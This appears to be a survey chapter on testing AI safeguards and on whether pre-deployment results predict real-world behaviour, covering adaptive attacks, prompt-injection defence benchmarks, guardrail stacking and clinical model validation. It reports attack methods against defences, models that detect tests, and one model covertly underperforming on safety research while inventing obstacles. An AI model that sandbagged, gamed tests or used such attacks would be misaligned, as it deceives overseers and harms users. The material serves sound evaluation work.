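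Tramèr and colleagues first read the paper and found nothing in the training method that seemed likely to hide the gradient, so ordinary gradient-based attacks should have worked. They then noticed some odd results. At a budget of 2%, the defence scored 30.4%, ahead of one of the best adversarially trained models at 27.8%, which was unlikely for a method of this kind. One attack also tended to do better than another that differed only in its starting point. Three of the paper's attacks were so similar that if one failed, the others probably would too.

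These oddities suggested that the attacks had stopped too early. The paper confirmed that the main attacks took only ten steps, each a tenth of the permitted change. With steps that small, an attack that starts from the original image can reach the edge of the permitted range only by moving in the same direction all ten times, so it has no spare steps to correct a mistake.

To check this, Tramèr and colleagues took the designers' own code and trained networks and strengthened the attack a little at a time:

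| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| As published | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack added | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Going beyond 250 steps made no difference, so the researchers tried new starting points instead. The added attack works in the opposite direction from the others, starting with a badly distorted image that the model already gets wrong and moving back towards the original.

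This was an ordinary evaluation error. Finding it took careful reading, but the stronger attack did not depend on how this defence worked. A standard test with enough steps and a second kind of attack would probably have exposed most of the problem.

Other defences among the thirteen required tailored attacks. One detector looked for images on which the model was unusually confident or sensitive to random noise. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues produced altered images whose internal scores resembled those of an ordinary photograph, and the detector caught none of them. Because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

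### Twelve defences for language models

Besides jailbreaks, language models face prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions for an agent in an email or web page that it will read. By 2025 researchers had published many defences against both kinds of attack, and had mostly tested them with old collections of attack prompts or with general-purpose attack programs run on small budgets.

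*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve such defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

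The most detailed results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools such as email and calendars. Nasr and colleagues compared the benchmark's own fixed attack with an automated search that could revise its attack up to 800 times. These are the success rates for two of the models and some of the defences:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
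|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a defence that did nothing would have received a perfect score on that test. In the adaptive search, PromptGuard made no difference on this model, while Spotlighting cut the success rate by more than a third. These figures come from one search on each of 80 scenarios, and results vary a good deal from run to run, so small differences in the table mean little.

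PIGuard looks like the best defence for Gemini, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defences for $20,000 in prizes. Between them, the participants beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants together succeeded in all of them. This compares one run of a program with the combined efforts of many people. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. The search also relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have far surpassed, so people's lead over programs may have shrunk or disappeared.

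Automatic graders were also unreliable. The attack programs sometimes learned to earn high scores without exposing a real failure in the defence, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand. In the competition, human judges had to rule on appeals because the automatic scoring had made mistakes. Grading errors can make a good defence look broken if the grader is too generous to attackers, or hide real failures if it is too strict. A fixed test that relies on a flawed grader gives repeatable results, but they contain the same errors each time.

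### Attackers with unlimited resources

A developer could object that these studies assume an unrealistic attacker. Few criminals have a research laboratory's computers, a copy of the defence and months to spare, so a defence that stops the rest might still be worth having.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how many resources it takes to break. They accept that a defence may rely on the attacker's lack of computing power, as encryption does, if breaking it would take more than current technology can deliver. They do not think a defence meets that standard if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day.

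A more practical answer is that most of the successful attacks in their own data took few attempts. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, the search typically needed 14 attempts to find its first success, compared with 13 against the undefended model. Across all the AgentDojo results, the highest typical figure for any defence and model was 110 attempts, which anyone with an account could make in an afternoon. These counts leave out the scenarios in which the search never succeeded.

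The objection still matters to someone deciding whether to use a defence. PIGuard raised the typical number of attempts on Gemini from 13 to 46 and stopped 29% of the attacks. A company that also suspends accounts after 20 suspicious requests might find that useful, if it could tolerate the lost work. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are worth having as one layer against unsophisticated attackers. Their findings rule out the much stronger claims that designers based on fixed tests.

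### Standard tests as a minimum

Adaptive testing depends on the tester's judgement, which often fails. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines sometimes tested their defences badly. They therefore built AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and leaves the user no settings to choose. Three of the attacks use gradients, and the fourth uses random search. An image counts as robust only if it withstands all four.

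Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. For 48 of them, it found a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. For the remaining model, it came within 0.03 points of the designers' result, which had taken far more computation. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

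A common test also makes defences comparable. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used AutoAttack to build a public leaderboard on which all models in a category face the same budget. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), *RobustBench* is still the most widely used benchmark of its kind. *VanillaBench* adds the scores of undefended models, which the leaderboard lacks, and finds that robust models still lose a substantial amount of ordinary accuracy.

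The RobustBench leaderboard excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimisation procedure to classify each image, because no standard attack is known to work reliably on them. It also flags a model as possibly needing an adaptive attack when the random search lowers its accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished.

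The first model to trigger the warning shows what a fixed test can miss. Each layer of its network keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, which makes the gradient almost useless. The designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and when Croce and colleagues ran the random search 30 times instead of once, it fell to 7.4%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a closely related model from a reported 50.0% to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over thousands of points around each image. The standard test showed that the original claim was wrong, but it still overestimated the defence's robustness.

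For other defences, the standard test seems to be nearly as good as any available. In an early version of the leaderboard, the top three models' scores under AutoAttack were within 0.06 points of their scores under the best reported attack. All three used forms of adversarial training, which many people had attacked for years. Testers can trust AutoAttack on models like these because adaptive attackers have failed to do much better, but they have no such reason to trust it on a new kind of defence.

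Language models have no test with a comparable record, but controlled comparisons are still useful. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) ran 19 attacks and 15 defences under common rules, including the same number of tries for all attacks in a category. Vicuna, an older model, gave a harmful answer to 58% of plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, within five tries and to 98% within 80. Two papers that used different limits on tries could therefore report very different success rates for the same attack and the same model.

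Luo and Han found that no single defence was best in every setting, but some combinations blocked many more attacks while barely lowering the quality of ordinary answers. Their results also show that a fixed set of attacks can quickly go out of date. Prompts that ask the model to play an unrestricted character worked well on Vicuna, but on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 they succeeded at most 1% of the time, while the plain requests succeeded 5–7% of the time. A benchmark of such prompts would now make almost any model look safe.

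### Proofs and enforced limits

Certified robustness avoids the choice between fixed and adaptive attacks by replacing the attack with a proof. One method calculates the range of values that each neuron could produce. Suppose a neuron computes 2*a* − *b*, and the permitted changes to an image allow *a* and *b* each to lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The neuron's output then lies between 0.2 and 0.8. A program uses these ranges to calculate the ranges for later neurons, through to the network's final scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct category is higher than the highest possible score for any other, no permitted change can alter the answer.

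The ranges are often wider than necessary. If *a* and *b* are always equal, 2*a* − *b* stays between 0.4 and 0.6, but the program computes a wider range because it treats *a* and *b* as independent. The extra width accumulates from layer to layer, so the proof fails for many images that no attacker could exploit. The share of images with a proof is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound.

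The proven minimum accuracy of a defence can be close to its measured accuracy under attack. Croce and Hein tested a model for recognising handwritten digits that had been trained to be easy to certify. Its designers had proved that at least 93.32% of its answers were correct and could not be changed, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. The true figure must lie between these two, so only 64 of the 10,000 test images are in doubt.

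Digits are an easy case. In 2020, certified models could not compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the permitted changes were large. RobustBench leaves out certified bounds because they are often much too low. A proof also covers only the changes specified in it, so a proof about pixel changes would not protect against the marketplace's seller rotating the photograph. Testers of language models have no agreed limit on the changes that a proof would need to cover.

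Some developers of agents get firm guarantees by putting ordinary software between the model and its tools, instead of trying to make the model recognise malicious text. The software enforces fixed rules about which actions are allowed, whatever the model has read. For example, it might let a hospital's booking agent view appointments but not send messages outside the hospital.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warn that developers have tested out-of-band defences mostly on fixed benchmarks, as happened with the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke. In their proposed threat model for adaptive tests, the attacker controls at least one source of text that the agent reads, knows the complete design and can keep revising the attack, but can't alter the model or the software that enforces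 the rules.

They then tried this on a system called Progent with a small open model, averaging the results of three runs. Progent reduced the success rate of the benchmark's attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack, written with knowledge of Progent, succeeded 2.6% of the time. The low rate is encouraging, but an adaptive attack should normally do better than one that ignores the defence, and Tramèr and colleagues treat a lack of improvement as a warning sign. Narisetty and colleagues used a single handwritten attack pattern and say that stronger attacks remain untried.

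The choice of tasks also affects such a test. Some systems have the agent plan all its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues excluded these systems because the attack could not succeed in most of their scenarios. They suggest testing such systems on tasks in which the agent's actions properly depend on what it reads. If the booking agent only has to file a referral letter, nothing in the letter can change its plan, but if it has to book whatever appointment the letter requests, the letter must influence its actions, and a forged letter might cause harm without breaking any rule.

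### Finding out which safeguard did the work

A test can measure a whole system correctly and still mislead people about one part of it. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests on its own. After the developer adds a guardrail, a separate program that screens requests, the guardrail blocks 50 and the model refuses another 20 of those that get through. The guardrail appears to have stopped 50 requests, but the system as a whole refuses only ten more than before. (These numbers are invented.)

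Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, studied how much of a system's refusing a guardrail actually does. They could count this exactly because the guardrail answers every blocked request with the same fixed message. They sent 100 disguised harmful requests to each of two models, with the same guardrail in front, and varied only what the guardrail could read:

| What the guardrail reads | Its share of all refusals |
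|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, because the request is in an image | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 41–45% |
| The original request, before the attacker disguised it | 99% |

The last condition can't occur in real use, because a defender never sees the request without its disguise. But Zhang and colleagues found that published test programs could create it by accident. The programs stored each request in a single field, with no way to separate the disguised version the attacker sent from the original in the benchmark. Researchers who reused the code would have repeated the error without noticing, and rerunning the test would have produced the same flawed result.

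A system can refuse most requests even if its guardrail blocks none of them. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, which put the request in an image, one system refused all 100 requests and another refused 91. The first system's guardrail could read images and blocked 99 of the requests. The second system's guardrail could read only text and blocked none, so its developer was relying entirely on the model to refuse. The researchers stress that such a system may still be safe, though not because of its guardrail.

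Developers often stack several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. How well this works depends on whether they fail on the same inputs. If two safeguards let through shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of attacks, and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two defences each let through 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. This rises to 6.4% if their failures have a correlation of 0.6.

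*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) distinguishes three things a tester might measure. The first is whether the same harmful requests succeed against both safeguards when the attacker writes a separate prompt for each safeguard. The second is whether the same prompt gets past both, which is the case the formula describes. The third is how often an attacker succeeds against the complete stack. Results for one don't predict the others, because a prompt written to get past one safeguard may be easy for another to catch.

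They tested seven safeguards, mainly on Vicuna. When the attacker wrote new prompts for each safeguard, pairs of safeguards failed on many of the same requests. But two runs of the same attack with no safeguard also succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Much of the overlap arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others. The experiment therefore doesn't support the hope that different-looking safeguards fail independently, but it doesn't show that they share a weakness either.

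Testing the parts separately also made the whole stack look better than it was. Wherever the results were precise enough to compare, more attacks got through the assembled stack than the separate tests had implied. The stack also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% implied by the separate tests.

The ranking of safeguards could also depend on the attack. Of the seven safeguards, only a classifier that screens requests and answers made a large difference against the main attack, cutting its success rate from 74% to 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second kind of attack with a thirtieth of the budget. It succeeded 19% of the time against the same classifier, so testing with the first attack alone would have underestimated the risk by a factor of six.

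### Testing a new defence

Suppose a supplier offers the hospital a guardrail for its booking agent and says that it stops 98% of injected instructions. The studies above suggest this procedure:

1. Write down the claim and the threat model. Find out which attacks the supplier used, how many tries each had, and whether anyone designed them for this guardrail.
2. Run the agent without the guardrail on the same attacks and on ordinary bookings. If the attacks rarely succeed anyway, the 98% means nothing.
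3. Run the best available standard test. If the guardrail fails, reject it or send it back, since a more skilled attacker will only do better.
4. Read the design and the supplier's results for anything odd, such as an adaptive attack that does no better than a fixed one. Work out what the guardrail can't see.
5. Give people who did not build the guardrail full details of it, a fixed number of hours and a reward for breaking it. Let them use automated tools, and have them attack the complete agent.
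6. Check the successful attacks by hand, along with a sample of the failures, and count which safeguard stopped each one.
7. Report the most successful attack, what it cost and how many ordinary bookings the guardrail blocked. Add every successful attack to the regression tests.

Two hospitals that follow this procedure may get different results, because one may hire better attackers. They can make the conditions repeatable by fixing the attackers' access, hours and budget, and what counts as success. If the attackers fail, the hospital can say that a named team could not break the guardrail in, say, 200 hours. That claim is narrower than "98% secure", but a critic can judge how strong the evidence is.

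Researchers could settle much of the dispute by choosing new defences at random, recording their scores on a standard test, and then paying independent teams to attack them. If the teams rarely lowered the scores for some type of defence by more than a point or two, a fixed test would be good enough for that type. RobustBench already lists its standard result beside the best result from any attack, which provides some of this evidence for image classifiers. For language models, the comparison would have to be repeated as attackers improve, because a standard test that matches the best attackers this year may fall well behind them next year.

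## Does passing before deployment predict behaviour in use

A guardrail that resists a named team for 200 hours has passed under the conditions of that test. Whether it will do as well in the hospital is a question of external validity, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes as whether results from test conditions generalise to real-world conditions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity. Developers can put most of their effort in before release if they trust their tests. Otherwise, they have to release the system slowly, watch what happens and be ready to reverse the release.

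A common reason for results not to carry over is distribution shift, a difference between the data in the test and the data in use. Sometimes a team can calculate its effect. The hospital's drafting model was right on 94% of X-rays of standing patients and 50% of those of patients lying down, and a tenth of the test images showed patients lying down. If *s* is a group's share of the images and *a* is the model's accuracy on that group, then

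overall accuracy = sum over groups of *s* × *a*.

In the test this came to 90%. If 30% of patients are lying down during a winter flu outbreak, the same formula gives 81%, which the hospital can work out in advance. The hospital numbers are again invented. But the formula works only if accuracy within each group stays the same. A new brand of scanner can change the images, and the old test results don't show how accurate the model will be on the changed images.

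### A sepsis warning that often came too late

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't, so random scores would give 0.5.

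*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.63. With the alert threshold at a score of 6, it raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). About one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

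The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between claimed and measured accuracy to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor orders antibiotics at 10:00, the model's score jumps at 10:15 and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at noon. A careless test would credit the model with 105 minutes' warning, although the doctor had acted first. The Michigan researchers excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

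An ordinary held-out test set would not have exposed this flaw, because its labels would have had the same faults. Epic could have found it before release by counting only the scores from before treatment and judging them against a clinical definition of sepsis.

Epic replaced that model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tracked the new version across 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Each health system had first adjusted the model using data from its own past patients.

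| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new model beat the old one at every site, and its results are close to or better than the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. But a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected, or get far more alerts. The last row counts patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for these patients, so at Michigan it could not have given a reliable early warning in 30% of sepsis cases, whatever its AUROC.

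The score also depends on what the tester counts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many studies evaluate such models patient by patient, although the models make new predictions throughout a stay. At Michigan, Wong, Currey and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.82 for the new model when they counted each encounter once, and 0.72 when they counted every prediction during the stay. The second figure is more useful to a nurse who has to respond to each alert.

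### Accurate models in real clinics

Google's model for detecting diabetic retinopathy was accurate, but clinics couldn't always use it. Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that can cause blindness, and Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. In the laboratory, the model detected the disease in photographs of the retina with more than 90% accuracy. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the model in eleven Thai clinics.

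The system rejected photographs that were too poor to judge safely. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), it rejected more than a fifth of all photographs, partly because nurses often worked in poor light. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections delayed the other patients. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

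A small test would have revealed the rejections. If the clinics' own nurses had taken 200 photographs in their usual rooms, a rejection rate of 20% would have had a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. The test only had to count rejections, so nobody would have needed to diagnose the patients. Uploading the same photographs from each clinic would have revealed the delays. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that the team changed the procedure during the study so that eye specialists reviewed rejected photographs together with the patient's records, which avoided some unnecessary journeys.

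Image quality can depend heavily on who takes the picture. The Hospitalist reports that 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were unusable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. The specialist clinics had a trained photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care.

How well a chatbot performs in use depends partly on what its users tell it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised study with 1,298 people. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), the three language models in the study identified the relevant medical condition in 94.9% of scenarios when given prepared descriptions. When members of the public described the problem in conversation, the figure was below 34.5%, and they did no better than a control group without AI. Science News' *Real-world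 medical questions stump AI chatbots* attributes the poor results to how the volunteers prompted the chatbots. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. A developer can find out whether they do only by testing with people, because a prepared description already contains details a patient might leave out.

A developer can spot some of these problems without running a test. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) proposes listing a benchmark's assumptions and checking each one against the intended use. In its example, medical licensing questions contain all the necessary information and require a single answer, but doctors learn about a patient gradually and would consult the model several times. Neither assumption holds in use, so a high score on those questions is weak evidence that the model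 would help doctors.

### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that two models trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different ways, which distribution shift alone would not explain. They call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data. Nothing in the process favours one of these models over another, so which one the developer gets is a matter of chance.

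D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers with identical code and data, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the network's starting values. On ordinary test images, the classifiers' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Distribution shift explains the lower average, and underspecification explains why accuracy varied so much more between models. A model's rank on the ordinary images barely predicted its rank on the pixelated ones.

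The same thing happened with medical images. Ten retinopathy models that differed only in the random seed for the last stage of training performed similarly on photographs from familiar cameras. Their results varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data. Two of the models had equally accurate confidence estimates on all four familiar camera types, but the accuracy of those estimates clearly differed on the fifth.

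To detect underspecification, a developer can train the model several times with different seeds and run every copy on stress tests, which cover specific conditions expected in use. If all copies fail alike, the training data or the task is probably at fault. For example, a model might learn to recognise skin cancer from the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. If some copies pass and others fail, the developer can pick one that passes and confirm the choice on fresh data.

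Training a frontier language model 50 times to measure how much the copies vary is impractical. D'Amour and colleagues varied only the final stage of training, which takes much less computation. At a minimum, a developer should run the stress tests on the exact model it plans to release. If the hospital's supplier retrains its classifier and it scores 94% again, the new version may still handle a fifth scanner brand quite differently from the old one.

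### Reliability compared with accuracy

An agent's accuracy is its average success rate, but users also need to know whether it will succeed again on the same task and how badly it can fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve measures based on four properties from the engineering of aircraft, nuclear plants and cars.

**Consistency** is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task, its consistency of outcome is

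average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)².

Suppose one agent always completes the same eight of ten tasks and never completes the other two. Another completes each task in four runs out of five. Both are 80% accurate, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0.36. A company could give the first agent only the eight tasks it can do. Other measures compare an agent's actions and costs between runs.

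**Robustness** is an agent's accuracy under a disturbance divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The tester rewords instructions, makes tools fail and changes the format of the data. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% with reworded instructions scores 0.75.

**Predictability** is whether the agent's confidence matches its results. Its two parts are calibration and discrimination. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because its confidence doesn't separate the tasks it will complete from those it will fail.

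**Safety** is 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations), where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. The safety score can still hide one, because an agent that commits the most severe violation in 1% of tasks gets 0.99, the same as an agent that commits the mildest in 4%. A buyer should therefore ask for the number of violations at each severity level.

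The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one with 165 general assistant tasks and the other with 26 customer service tasks for an airline. The agents tried each task five times, and also tried five rewordings of it. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only moderately on the customer service tasks and barely on the assistant tasks.

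| Measure | Change in newer models |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Little improvement; smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so |
| Robustness to tool failures and format changes | Already near the maximum for most models |
| Robustness to rewording | Modest improvement, with large differences between models |
| Calibration | Clear improvement |
| Discrimination | Better on customer service, but flat or worse on assistant tasks |
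| Safety | Far fewer violations; wrong charges and refunds remained the most common |

Higher accuracy can lower consistency. An agent that never completes a task is perfectly consistent on it. If a better agent completes it in three runs out of five, accuracy rises from 0% to 60%, while consistency falls from 1 to 0.04. Consistency has to rise again as accuracy approaches 100%, so part of the plateau may be temporary.

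These results also come from before deployment. Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and a language model to judge safety. They did not check whether agents with higher reliability scores cause fewer problems for customers. They argue most convincingly against using accuracy alone, especially for agents that work without supervision. A coding assistant that is right 90% of the time can be useful if a programmer reviews its work, but an agent with the same accuracy that issues refunds by itself would make a mistake in about one case in ten.

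### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Volkswagen exploited the same weakness in emissions testing by programming diesel cars to recognise the official test and reduce their emissions while it lasted. A language model can do this without being programmed to, because it can detect clues such as an implausible company name or a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave.

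Evaluators can measure evaluation awareness by asking the model whether a transcript comes from a test, or by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. The second method misses cases where the model recognises the test but doesn't mention it. Neither method shows whether recognising the test changed the model's behaviour. To find that out, evaluators need to compare its behaviour on pairs of tasks that differ only in the clues that suggest a test.

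Suppose a model recognises 60% of its tests and misbehaves in 1% of those, but misbehaves in 6% of the tests it mistakes for real work. The measured rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6% = 3%. If the model never suspects a test once customers are using it, the rate in use would be 6%, twice the measured rate. This assumes that the recognised and unrecognised tests were otherwise alike. If the model mostly recognises the most tempting scenarios, the 1% and 6% rates can't be compared fairly, which is another reason to use paired tests.

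Published rates of evaluation awareness are hard to compare. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that claims about it need explicit conditions, denominators and scoring procedures. For example, Anthropic achieved a 47.3% fall by making Petri's scenarios more realistic, but this is a relative change, so it could mean a fall from 40% of transcripts to 21%, or from 4% to 2%. Evaluators can also replay records of real work, as OpenAI does, and compare how a model behaves when it believes it is being monitored with how it behaves when it doesn't.

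OpenAI tested for a related flaw after its staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, from November 2026, describes matched coding tasks presented either as safety research or as research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other, and it didn't disclose that it was doing worse work.

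A tester who had given Astra only the safety version would have seen a score of 10% and probably concluded that the tasks were hard. OpenAI's monitors also mostly missed the behaviour. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap, so a clean result for one model did not predict how the next would behave. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The gap was associated with Astra's ethical doubts, and OpenAI says that for many such tasks, like teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right.

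The paired test worked because staff already suspected which difference mattered. A hospital could likewise give its drafting model the same X-rays twice, labelled "audit" the first time and "routine" the second, but it can't run such a test for every task and every detail that might affect the model.

### Results that did carry over

A list of failures makes tests look less useful than they are, because people seldom write about models that performed as their tests predicted. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this bias by collecting every published external validation of one company's models that they could find. They found 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients.

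| What Epic's model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Outside AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis (old version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Death, for planning end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The company's figures for the first two models were almost exactly right, though the comparison for intensive care rests on a single outside study. The figure for readmission was slightly too high, and the last three were far off. Disputed labels can explain the sepsis result but not the others, since people rarely dispute whether someone died or missed an appointment. The end-of-life model's performance seems to depend on the patients. It scored 0.82 in a study of 215,731 older adults, but only 0.73 and 0.71 in two much smaller studies of cancer patients.

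An accurate average also doesn't guarantee a good result at any particular hospital. The outside results for the deterioration model ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. A hospital can use the company's figure to decide whether a model is worth trying, but it needs its own data before relying on the model.

The Thai retinopathy model also stayed accurate in use. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine sites in the national screening programme. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease and caught 91.4% of cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the images. The laboratory test had correctly predicted how well the model could read a usable photograph, but it had not covered how many photographs would be usable or what would happen to patients whose photographs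 were not. Google reports that the model has since supported more than 600,000 screenings.

Tests can also predict which of two quite different models will do better. D'Amour and colleagues compared their 50 classifiers with a larger kind of model trained on far more images. The larger kind scored 86.2% on ordinary images, against 75.9% for the classifiers, and did better on every stress test they reported, including pixelated images (55.5% against 19.7%). Accuracy on ordinary images predicted stress test results when the difference was ten points, but not when the models were within a fraction of a point of each other.

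### Shadow deployment and limited release

In shadow deployment, also known as silent testing, a model processes real inputs as they arrive, but nobody acts on its outputs. The hospital could run a new classifier on every X-ray for a month while radiologists work as before. It would learn how often the files fail to load, how many images the model flags and, once the radiologists' reports are in, how often the model was right. Such a trial would have revealed the problems with the old sepsis model's scores and the Thai photographs. A silent trial can't show how radiologists will respond to the flags, because they never see them.

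Silent testing delays the benefits of a better model. Wong, Currey and colleagues wanted to run both sepsis models silently side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care, so they switched to the new model and kept the old one running in the background for comparison.

Showing alerts to doctors can also distort the measure of the alerts' accuracy. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics and the patient's organs were failing. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which meets half of the definition and makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. If early treatment prevents organ failure, a useful alert can be counted as a false alarm. The researchers compared the rate of sepsis with earlier years and found no significant change, which makes a large distortion less likely. The hospital could learn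 more by withholding a random share of alerts, but it would have to accept that some of them might have helped patients.

The next step is a limited release to a few users or for low-risk tasks. Suppose a supplier's model drafts a million X-ray reports a week for all its customers, and one in 20,000 contains a dangerous error. A full release would produce about 50 such errors a week. If the supplier starts with 1% of the reports, it should expect one error every two weeks, with a 95% chance of at least one within six weeks. It should expect three errors in that time, instead of 300 with a full release. If radiologists notice only half of the errors, the supplier needs twelve weeks to have the same chance of learning about at least one.

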